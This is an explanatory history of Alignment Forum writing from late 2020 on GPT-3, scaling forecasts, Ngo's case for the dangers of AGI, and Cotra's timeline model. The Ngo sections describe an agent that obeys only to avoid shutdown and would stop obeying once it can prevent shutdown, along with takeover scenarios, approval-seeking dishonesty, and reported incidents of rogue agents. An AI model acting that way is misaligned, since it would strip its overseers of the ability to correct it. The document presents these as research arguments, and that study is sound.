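# The Alignment Forum from July to December 2020

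## What was the Alignment Forum in mid-2020, and what did its writers think GPT-3 meant?

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. The team behind LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the future of technology, opened it in 2018. Anyone can read it, but only members approved by the moderators can post. Every post also appears on LessWrong, where any registered user can comment, so the discussions in 2020 included both professional researchers and pseudonymous programmers. Many members worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

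Much of their writing concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained on. In 2020, people's views of how near AGI was depended largely on how they interpreted the progress of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

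Loss measures how badly a model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Scaling means giving a model more parameters, data and training compute while keeping the method largely the same.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the internet. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. The hardware company Lambda calculated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020) that this much computation would take 355 years on a single top-end graphics processor of the day and cost $4.6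 million at the lowest cloud prices it could find.

Writers commented more on how people could use GPT-3 than on its size. To get French translations, someone writes a few English sentences, each followed by its French version, then adds a new English sentence and lets GPT-3 continue. The examples in the prompt replace what used to be a separate round of training, and the model's parameters don't change. Researchers call this few-shot learning. Richard Ngo, whose case for the dangers of AGI appeared on the Forum that autumn, cited GPT-3 as an example of a system that generalises to new tasks. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew the broader lesson that models had kept improving with size, even though many people, including Gwern, had expected diminishing returns from such a large increase.

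### Could scaling alone reach AGI?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who was then studying AI safety in his spare time, asked in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) whether a Transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, performs the right kind of computation for general intelligence. He thought the answer was far from obvious, rated his confidence as very low, and nearly deleted the post.

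Byrnes starts from a theory of the brain in which the neocortex holds many small generative models, each of which predicts something about the next sensory input. In this theory, a person understands a scene by finding a combination of models whose predictions fit the input and one another. The models for "purple" and "jar" combine easily, but those for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so no combined model forms. The search can run as long as needed, which is why someone who stares at a picture of a camouflaged animal may find it after a minute.

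Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process, with each of its 96 layers doing something like one round of the negotiation between models. But the fixed number of layers limits how many rounds it can run. It would also learn slowly. Byrnes was sure that GPT-N, his name for a scaled-up successor, could learn a concept such as quantum capacitance from many texts. He doubted that it could learn the concept from one good explanation, as a physics student can, and doubted even more that it could have invented it.

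A commenter replied that GPT-3 sometimes correctly answered a question it had first got wrong if the prompt led it to talk the problem through, because each sentence it generated became input for the next. Byrnes granted this "to some extent", but worried that the network might spend 30 layers recovering an idea it had written down and have few left for building on it. Inventing a new gadget might take 500 insights, each resting on earlier ones, and he thought these would have to be stored in the network's parameters. The commenter asked why the remaining 66 layers were not enough, and whether human working memory was really any better.

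On deliberation the commenter has had the better of it. From 2024 developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and results on hard problems improved as the chains grew. Byrnes's claim about storing new concepts permanently is a separate one, and longer chains do not settle it. (He added a note in 2023 warning readers not to assume that he still held the views in the post.)

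Byrnes did withdraw one supporting argument. He had cited the tree search that DeepMind's engineers wrote into the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of a computation that neural networks could imitate only with a prohibitive amount of computing, perhaps a million times as much. Gwern answered that the networks in such programs play very strongly without any search, and that a larger network could provide most of what search adds. Byrnes then claimed only that any given architecture does some computations inefficiently. That is much easier to defend, but it gives no particular reason to think that Transformers lack what AGI needs.

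Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, had nearly the opposite worry, that scaling would work and that the money for it was already available. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones (2020) defined an overhang as a period in which people could build transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world at least matches that of the industrial revolution) but have not realised it. When somebody does, the resulting system is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones thought the world was already in an overhang, and was answering a remark by the pseudonymous member orthonormal, in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, that the progress of these models "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". If AGI arrives while it still strains the available computers, it has less spare hardware to expand into.

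GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so Jones argued that $1 billion for a model 100 times larger was entirely affordable. He also thought compute was overpriced. GPT-3's bill implied a price of about $1,000 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the price of consumer graphics cards implied a floor near $25. Jones doubted that anyone would reach that floor in practice.

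He then looked for something other than money that might stop a scale-up:

| Possible limit | Jones's estimate in July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Data | A model 1,000 times larger would want 10 trillion tokens; the world's 130 million books alone hold more words than that |
| Chips | GPT-3 used processors worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling 100-fold at once could exhaust supply |
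| Networking | Linking 500,000 processors might prove a serious problem, though he expected engineers to find ways round it |
| Running costs | About $2 per page of output at 1,000 times the scale, still cheap beside human labour |

He concluded that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and elsewhere, "with timelines measured in months".

Readers wanted to know why, in that case, Google had not done it already. Gwern answered that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction. Google Brain cared about products, and DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece on the model of the brain, whereas OpenAI, with less money, had bet on scale. One reader worried that such a persuasive comment would encourage other companies to compete. Jones thought any technology executive would have had the idea unprompted, but someone objected that carmakers had known for years that the future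 was electric and had still been slow to change. Another objection was that OpenAI's scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to model size, data and compute, looked likely to break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, and GPT-3 had already used about 3,600. If so, data would run short well before money did.

Nine months later, in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones called his post "shrill". Nobody had announced a project near 100 times GPT-3's compute, and he admitted that he had mistaken his own reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He still believed the budgets existed and the hard part was persuading the people who controlled them. In 2022 Gwern reported that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved enormously towards scaling, so Jones seems to have been wrong mainly about how fast labs would scale up.

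The same thread contains a different overhang argument, which does not depend on anyone's budget. Training a large network costs millions of times more than running it once, so whoever can afford to train an AGI can immediately afford to run thousands of copies. One reader found the cost of training reassuring, reasoning that a system so expensive to train could not quickly retrain itself into something stronger. Gwern replied that it would not need to start over, because adapting a trained network to a related task takes a small fraction of the original compute, and GPT-3 could often do a new task given only examples in its prompt.

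### Does a text predictor tell you what it knows?

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can be false. Abram Demski (2020) took up a narrow version of this problem on 8 July in *How "honest" is GPT-3?*, asking whether the model's explanations of what it has written have anything to do with how it produced the text.

Demski, a researcher at MIRI, discussed a conversation in which Gwern had asked GPT-3 for cat puns. GPT-3 produced "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and, when pressed, explained that one could replace "fish" with "cats". The pun and the explanation both fail, seemingly in the same way. Demski saw three possibilities. GPT-3 might be bad at making puns and separately bad at explaining them, in which case it would be meaningless to call its explanation "honest". It might use the same poor grasp of puns for both tasks and explain them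 as well as that grasp allows. Or it might understand puns well but explain them badly because it imitates people, who often explain jokes badly. He guessed that the two skills were separate.

He proposed training GPT-3 further on puns alone and checking whether its explanations also improved. If they did, the two tasks would share knowledge. The explanations might still be dishonest, because a model could also use that knowledge to work out which answers people will find convincing. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had described this strategy in an earlier post.

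Gwern ran a simpler test that Demski had also suggested, giving GPT-3 worked explanations of several puns and then asking it about jokes that other people had written. For the old telephone joke about catching a running refrigerator, the model located the pun in "go shopping" and "go chasing" and mentioned the film *Scarface*. Gwern concluded that it "fails abysmally", probably because GPT-3 receives text in multi-letter chunks that hide how words are spelled and sound. That is a little harsh, since the model did roughly explain the joke about the door that is "ajar". Still, GPT-3 understood puns so poorly that it had little to be honest or dishonest about, and the test left Demski's question open for subjects it did understand.

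Donald Hobson raised another possibility, that GPT-3 could have written better but was imitating real AIs. The dialogue labelled one speaker as an AI, and most dialogue by real AIs on the internet is poor. GPT-3 similarly answers misspelled prompts with misspelled text. Gwern had looked for this effect and found no difference between prompts that mentioned an AI and prompts that did not. Fictional AIs, which usually speak well, may outnumber real ones in the training data.

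In July 2020, Matthew Barnett asked the Forum what specific dangers would arise if someone asked GPT-N to write an Alignment Forum post. The idea is appealing because a future model might know more about alignment than any researcher and could write up the solution. But a pure text predictor continues a page with whatever would probably come next. After the title of a Forum post, that is probably a post about as good as the ones Forum members write. Greater scale makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't change what the model predicts. Developers can change the target by training the model on human approval, but then they face Christiano's problem that answers people rate highly need not be true.

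About a year later, a group of researchers on the Forum measured part of this. According to The Observer's *The truth about artificial intelligence?*, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in fields from health to law, and put them to GPT-3 and three other models. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating popular errors.

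### How far would more scale go?

On 18 December 2020, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) tried to quantify what a model 100 or 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be able to do, which neither Jones nor Byrnes had said.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for eight models of increasing size. Finnveden used all eleven of its task categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, choosing the right ending for a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, arithmetic, and unscrambling letters. He plotted the scores against loss and brought in compute later, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was far more data than the small models needed, so the compute used to train them overstated how much their scores required.

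To compare tasks of different kinds he rescaled every score:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a four-way multiple-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes a normalised score of 50%. When Finnveden plotted these scores against the logarithm of the loss, most categories rose in nearly straight lines and at similar rates, which surprised him because the tasks were so different. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat through the smaller models and then climbed fast, which he attributed to their being narrow tasks with a single trick to learn. Scores on a set of reasoning questions that its makers had written specifically to fool language models barely changed until the full-sized GPT-3.

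Next he extended the lines. A straight line was the optimistic guess, and he expected it to fail somewhere above 90%, where progress usually slows. He preferred an S-shaped curve that bends halfway up as a central estimate, though he thought this more likely to underestimate future models than overestimate them. Eight data points were too few to tell where the real bend would come.

The last step was to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss. On the trend in OpenAI's paper, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.048, so halving it takes nearly two million times as much compute. Finnveden used a related formula that predicts loss from parameters and data, then calculated the number of operations required and their cost. He concluded that near-ceiling scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it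 more likely than not that they would arrive at between 100,000 and a million times GPT-3's compute. That much compute would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, or $1 billion to $10 billion after five to ten years of expected improvement in hardware and software.

Data looked scarce but sufficient. The largest public collection of web text held a little under a trillion words, and Google's scanned books might add four trillion higher-quality words. He expected a model with near-ceiling scores to be able to take over customer service, much of a personal assistant's work and routine programming, but thought it probably still wouldn't be transformative. Its size, around 10¹⁵ parameters, was close to the median Ajeya Cotra had derived from the human brain in her draft forecast of transformative AI.

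Models did well on the benchmarks sooner than that. Finnveden updated his graphs twice, adding Google's PaLM in 2022 and the next models from Google and OpenAI in *PaLM-2 & GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, up from GPT-3's 79.3%, and 96.3% on a set of hard school science questions, up from 51.5%. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, still some way from the ceiling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 100 times GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman put the cost at more than $100 million. Even Finnveden's lower bound for the compute needed was about ten times too high.

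Part of the reason is that DeepMind showed in 2022 that models sized according to the older scaling laws were too large for their training data, so the same compute could achieve a lower loss. GPT-4's training data may also have contained some of the test questions. But Finnveden had said that his curves would probably be conservative, and they were.

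## Why did Richard Ngo think AGI could be dangerous?

Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, began posting *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) on 28 September, shortly after leaving technical safety research for a PhD. The six posts run to about 15,000 words. Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments that AGI might be dangerous, because the early ones had little to do with modern machine learning and the recent ones were short and scattered. He meant only to summarise these arguments but ended up making his own case.

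He calls it the second species argument. Humans control the Earth because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and build advanced technology. If people build machines that are better at this and don't want to obey, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" and lose its say over the future. Ngo breaks the argument into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
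2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

He claims a significant chance that all of this happens unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

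Someone who gave each of the four factors an 80% chance would put the chance of all four at about 41%. Ngo gave no numbers, but he was most confident of the first factor, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second, that AGIs will be agents with large-scale goals. The argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Much more intelligent than humans

Ngo distinguishes two ways of building capable AI, which he treats as ends of a spectrum. In the task-based approach, engineers train a system separately for each job, much as they had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. The programs that play Go and StarCraft are examples. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns skills on some tasks and applies them to others with little or no extra training, as GPT-3 does.

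Ngo expects the task-based approach to work well wherever data is plentiful, including in driving and perhaps most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. His example of a job it can't easily reach is chief executive. A chief executive's decisions about hiring and strategy depend on the company's culture, its competitors, its government and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. So Ngo thinks the first AI chief executive will train on something else, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and then apply what it learned to the job. Human executives do the same, since neither evolution nor childhood prepared them specifically for running a company.

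Once AIs match people, Ngo sees little reason for them to stop there. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and a neural network can be far larger than a brain. He sets the bar for superintelligence very high, at outperforming all of humanity working together without help from other advanced AI. More compute, better algorithms and better data would drive progress towards it, along with three processes that matter more as AIs improve:

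- **Replication.** Cheap copies of an AGI can divide a hard problem between them. Ngo calls such a group a collective AGI and expects superintelligence to take this form by default.
- **Cultural learning.** AGIs can pass their discoveries to one another, as humans have done for the last ten thousand years.
- **Recursive improvement.** AGIs can improve the training of their successors, which then do the same.

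Ngo thought an AGI would be more likely to drive recursive improvement by designing a better training run than by rewriting its own source code, as a single AI did in older accounts. Neural networks get nearly all their ability from training, and he compared editing their parameters directly to trying to make a person smarter through brain surgery. A shortage of compute could delay the training run, however fast the AGI had new ideas. One reader doubted the comparison with surgery, because an AI can inspect its artificial neurons far more completely than a surgeon can inspect a brain.

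Ngo also argued that an AGI that wants its retrained successor to share its goals must solve much the same problem as today's safety researchers, which he thought should make people more optimistic about solving it first. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because an AGI may want to solve the problem and be unable to, and its wanting a solution doesn't make the problem easier for humans. The objection is right about difficulty, but humans would still gain time if an AGI that is careful about its goals had to wait before improving itself. Another reader pointed out that an AGI might not check whether its goals survive retraining, in which case it wouldn't wait.

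Rohin Shah, who summarised the sequence for his Alignment Newsletter, told Ngo that he had trouble seeing why it discussed these processes. Ngo replied that humans became smart through cultural evolution, and that the standard arguments for AI risk ignore this. He wanted to show that interactions between AGIs would matter as much as compute or algorithms.

He also predicted that AIs would eventually do most AI research. The best measurement of this so far comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic in 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*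 (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny, the speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of the research. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for about 40% of current progress, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old speed. That is close to Ngo's prediction but doesn't yet fulfil it. The compute shortage he thought possible has not appeared either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists among METR's main conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because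 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Agents with large-scale goals

Arguments for AI risk had usually relied on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. An agent will probably achieve its final goal more easily, whatever that goal is, if it survives, acquires resources and improves its technology, so agents with very different goals would all seek power. Ngo accepted this only for agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from power and who would pursue power to extremes. He called these traits goal-directed agency, and thought a superintelligent AI might lack them. It might care only about small-scale outcomes, or it might answer questions without wanting anything, as a calculator does sums.

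Ngo considered three existing accounts of which systems have goals of their own, and found problems with each. Expected utility theory describes an agent as choosing whatever gives the highest average score on some ranking of outcomes. But almost any behaviour maximises some such score, so the theory rules out very little. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking an "intentional stance", attributing to a system whatever goals help to predict what it does. Ngo replied that this works only if we already know which goals are likely, which nobody does for a network with a trillion parameters. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. (A mesa-optimiser is one that arises through training.) Ngo liked the idea of looking inside the system, but wasn't sure that even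 a human brain represents anything explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a person making plans from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps.

His own account lists six traits, each a matter of degree:

| Trait | What the system does | How it might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model might leave itself out of its picture of the world |
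| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Its training might limit the kinds of plan it considers |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | It might follow fixed rules, as people often do |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | It might care only about small-scale events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Its parts might pull in different directions |
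| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | It might carry on with its first plan regardless |

A calculator probably has none of these. A GPS navigator is somewhat consequentialist, because it routes drivers around congested roads, and it may have traces of the others. A question-answering system could be extremely capable and still lack planning or consequentialism.

One reader thought the first three traits together simply described an optimiser again, which would still need an objective for judging its plans. Ngo answered that his version requires the system to represent only the values of its choices, but admitted he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

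Ngo argued that training has to select for agency, which doesn't appear automatically as a system gets more intelligent. He could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer but have none of the six traits. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. By that logic, scientific research may be easier to automate than wanting things, which is much more deeply ingrained in humans.

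He also gave reasons to expect that training *will* select for agency. Agents that plan far ahead do better in complex environments, and companies will pay more for a system that can work out how to reach a goal by itself. An agent's goals can also extend beyond the setting in which it learned them. Evolution never selected people for caring about events several centuries away, yet some devote their lives to them. Similarly, an AI that researchers reward for gathering resources in a simulation might develop the goal of gathering as many resources as possible everywhere. By October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which its agents misbehaved around financial, medical and government data, as the journalist Emily Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These incidents are relevant to whether training leads to autonomous agency, but they don't establish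 that the agents had large-scale goals.

The longest exchange in the comments was about this last step. A reader asked whether an example of Bostrom's showed that even a modest goal leads to a grab for power. In the example, an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, converts the Solar System into computing hardware. Ngo said the example skips the most important part, which is what it means to "give an AI a goal". If researchers reward an AI for every maths problem it solves, and during training it can only think about the problems, it might learn to solve them by any means possible, or it might learn to solve them by thinking. He compared this to someone getting a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people don't think about coffee that way, and perhaps AIs won't think about their goals that way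 either.

Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was maybe a bad term, because he also had in mind how an agent thinks about its goal and whether it ignores the usual context. Another reader said this was a difference in agency rather than in goals. The distinction matters because it makes the second premise depend on how AIs generalise from training. Ngo said he was "pretty uncertain" how they would generalise by default.

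Someone else connected Ngo's approach with the researcher Ben Garfinkel's criticism that the classic arguments show many *possible* minds would behave destructively, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Ngo welcomed the comparison, though he didn't think Garfinkel had inspired him. A later commenter went further, arguing that no known training method could produce a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI that values only one trivial thing, because training on varied tasks gives a system varied values. This is a problem for the paperclip example but much less of one for Ngo's argument, which requires only that AGIs have some large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. Ngo was more worried that he had relied too much on comparing AGIs with people, but he saw no clear way to reason about them without that comparison.

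### Goals that conflict with ours

Ngo adopted Paul Christiano's notion of intent alignment, which concerns only what an AI is *trying* to do for people and excludes harm from incompetence. He expected AGIs to understand human wishes very well, since they would need to do so to be useful. He feared that they would not care about those wishes, much as a psychopath can know what morality demands without feeling bound by it.

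Researchers commonly divided the ways this could happen into outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means the training objective rewards the wrong behaviour. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or consent, so developers use something measurable or the approval of human judges instead, and some bad behaviour will score well on either. Inner misalignment means the system learns goals other than those the objective specifies.

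If trainers reward an agent for obeying them and shut down any agent that disobeys, the agent may come to value obedience, or it may come to value staying switched on and obey only because it has worked out that disobeying leads to shutdown. Either way, it behaves the same in training and earns the same reward. But an agent that obeys only to stay switched on loses its reason to obey once it can prevent its own shutdown.

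Ngo also thinks the example shows a flaw in the usual division. The trainers rewarded exactly the behaviour they wanted, so describing that behaviour better wouldn't have helped. A reward function *shapes* an agent's motives but doesn't define them. It is one tool among several, and he says researchers should ask what motives the whole training process, including its tasks and environments, is likely to produce. They could try to create situations in which the two agents would act differently, but this is hard to do safely, since the most informative test gives the agent a real chance to resist.

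Shah said he would have made somewhat different points, but thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity had work to do on alignment.

### Control of humanity's future

Ngo thought that even a superintelligent AI with bad goals would not automatically take over. He doubted that one modern human, sent back to the Stone Age with only modern knowledge, could conquer the world. He drew on two earlier disaster scenarios. In Christiano's, no single AI seizes power, but companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AIs until people can no longer recover if the systems fail together. In the scenario that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describe, one AI makes technological breakthroughs so far ahead of everyone else that it can take control by itself.

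Ngo named four factors that would affect whether people could prevent either outcome:

- **Speed.** The faster AI goes from human level to superintelligence, the less time people have to react.
- **Transparency.** People can stop a misaligned system more easily if they can tell what it is thinking and doing.
- **Deployment.** Developers can limit what an AI has access to, or run thousands of copies with few restrictions.
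- **Coordination.** Companies and governments that cooperate can afford more caution than those racing each other.

METR's findings make the first of these more pressing, but fast research doesn't mean that takeover is imminent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

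A commenter pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe without gaining control. It could attack civilisation, kill millions of people and be destroyed in the process. Disaster could therefore happen more easily than Ngo's fourth premise implies, although he was writing about the permanent loss of humanity's future.

Ngo warned against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. He thought a figure that low would probably mean that the field's basic concepts were confused and needed sorting out first.

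### What Ngo later revised

One of the first comments on the sequence asked what difference collective AGIs make to technical safety work. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo said they probably don't make a huge difference, because copies of the first AGI will be aligned if and only if the original is. He advised researchers to solve the problem for a single agent before relying on any interaction between many. He still thought that large numbers of copies would affect how AGI changes the world.

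In August 2022 he published a new version of the case, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He described earlier presentations, including his own from 2020, as framed mainly in terms of abstract principles, and argued instead from how developers might realistically train an AGI. He also made a stronger claim, which covered the two premises he had trusted least. In 2020 he had written of a significant chance that AGIs would pursue misaligned goals and take control. Now he thought that, without substantial action to prevent it, they would *likely* pursue goals that people find very undesirable.

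## When did Ajeya Cotra's draft expect transformative AI, and why?

On 18 September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, a short note linking to a very long forecast. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. The forecast filled four documents and came with a Python model and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. Rohin Shah's summary of it took up a whole issue of the Alignment Newsletter. Cotra asked readers not to share the work in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its key graphics on Twitter, because many numbers were still changing, there might be errors, and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view.

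Cotra counted AI as transformative if its impact was on the scale of the industrial revolution, which she took to mean raising the world economy's growth rate from about 3% a year to about 30%. She then narrowed the question to when a developer could afford to train one model capable of this, using methods like those of 2020 on a much larger scale.

Cotra's model has four inputs: the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, the price of compute, and the most a developer will spend on one training run. The last two determine how much compute a developer can afford. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer can afford the required compute by then.

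### How much compute would it take?

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no direct way to measure the first input. The human brain was the one working example of general intelligence, and she used biology to estimate the requirement in six ways, which she called biological anchors. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave each anchor a weight, meaning her probability that it was roughly right:

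| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing rate, with a training signal every second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's processing rate, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
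| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's processing rate, with a training signal every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's processing rate, with a training signal every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All six too low | | | 10% |

At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra multiplied this figure by 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more experience than people do. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, for example, had trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. Even after this adjustment, the estimate implied a large chance that some company could already have trained transformative AI for $1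 billion or less. Cotra thought somebody would have done so if it were possible, so she ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷, which raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸.

For the evolution anchor, she imagined 10²¹ creatures alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm, performing 10,000 operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds. The total number of operations is roughly the computation training would need if researchers' methods were no more efficient than natural selection.

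The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. All three start with a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. (A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in a second, which for text is three or four words.) A network of the usual design would then have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The anchors differ in horizon length, which is how much activity a model must complete before it receives one useful training signal. A language model predicting text gets a signal after every token, but a model learning to run a research project might not get one for months, until the results show whether its plan was good.

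Cotra's formula was:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is operations per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the estimated number of training signals needed for a model of that size. A typical medium horizon is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, so the central values give 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a probability distribution for each input rather than a single value, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

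She was most uncertain about horizon length, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person, which gradient descent can't do, so training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution did this for animals, but each test of whether one animal learned better than another took about a generation.

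She also had several reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for a sensible step immediately, as adults praise a child for doing homework long before the child benefits from it. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them to make a long decision. Developers have since done something close to this with models that write out their reasoning.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but needs only about 750 million parameters. Cotra was sceptical of it because, if it were right, a developer could have spent a few million dollars in 2020 to train a model that mastered an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Nobody had managed this, despite various attempts. With the number of parameters a neural network would normally have, it would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

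### From an anchor to a year

The remaining inputs are trends. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them, better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The price of compute halves every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run, which Cotra put at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

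With these inputs, and algorithms that halve the requirement every two and a half years, the medium-horizon anchor gives the following for 2045:

- **Requirement.** Ten halvings since 2020 cut it a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.
- **Price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. After ten halvings in price it buys 10²⁰.
- **Spending.** Ten doublings would take it from $1 billion to $1 trillion, so the limit applies. If the largest economy produces $40 trillion a year by then, the limit is $400 billion.

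A developer can therefore afford 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly more than the requirement. A year earlier, the developer could not quite have afforded enough. The full model repeats this calculation for the whole range of requirements under each anchor and weights the results. It includes a 10% chance that every anchor is too low, and assumes that in that case transformative AI will not arrive this century.

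Cotra's draft estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her best-guess settings gave 18% by 2036, according to *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, and she later gave roughly 15% as her overall estimate. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for early dates, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle might intervene, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her conservative settings moved the median to 2090, and her aggressive settings moved it to 2040.

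### The argument over the anchors

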